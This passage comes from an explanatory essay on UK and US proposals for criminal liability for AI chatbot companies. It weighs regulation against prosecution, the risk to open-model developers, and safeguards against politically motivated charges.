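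The Online Safety Act takes a more cautious approach to some child safety duties. Ofcom must first find a breach and order the company to correct it. The company commits a crime only if it then ignores the order without a reasonable excuse. This approach would give companies fair warning, but they would escape criminal punishment for anything that happened before the order.

### The case against a new crime

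The British government, like the Duke University professor Brandon Garrett, prefers regulation to prosecution in these cases. Sarah Jones, the minister responsible for the bill, told MPs that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots (Parallel Parliament). She argued that regulation would apply to foreign companies and cover image generators and AI toys, which Kidron's offences would miss. The government took a power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots that only generate answers from their own model, which the Act had left unregulated (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). It also promised to report on progress by the end of 2026.

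The argument about foreign companies is weak, because Parliament can also make a criminal offence apply to them, as it did with corporate manslaughter. Kidron replied that a power to make rules later would not help a child who is talking to a chatbot now. She also complained that the Online Safety Act had produced only one fine, of £55,000. This was wrong, since Ofcom had fined a pornography company £1 million three months earlier, though that amount would also be too small to worry Google.

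Regulation and criminal law are also less opposed than this debate suggested. British factories have safety rules and inspectors, and an employer who breaks the rules commits a crime. The strongest form of Garrett's position is therefore that a government should write the rules and fund the inspectors before it threatens anyone with a conviction. That position is compatible with a safety-rule offence but not with Uthmeier's plan as announced.

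New offences could especially harm people who publish open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw a model once someone else has downloaded it. Under Kidron's wording, a student who altered such a model and put it online could have faced five years in prison for what it later wrote. Californian legislators faced a similar objection in 2024 to an AI safety bill that would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They removed the perjury penalty, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

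A drafter can address most of this concern by judging open developers only on what they did before release, such as testing the model and publishing the results, and by making whoever runs the chatbot responsible for monitoring it. A volunteer who cannot afford a lawyer may still stop publishing models, even if the offence does not apply to him.

The fear of political prosecutions is harder to answer. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general used consumer protection law to demand information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A prosecutor with the same complaint and a vague criminal statute could search millions of conversations and would probably find one in which a disfavoured company's chatbot had "participated" in a crime.

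Britain could reduce the risk of politically motivated prosecutions by requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to any charge, as it does for corporate manslaughter. An American state could require a referral from an independent regulator before any charge. But voters elect most state attorneys general and district attorneys, and those officials would resist giving up control of their most prominent cases. In America, the better protection is a narrow offence, because a prosecutor who must point to a missed test or an ignored order has much less freedom to choose a target for political reasons.
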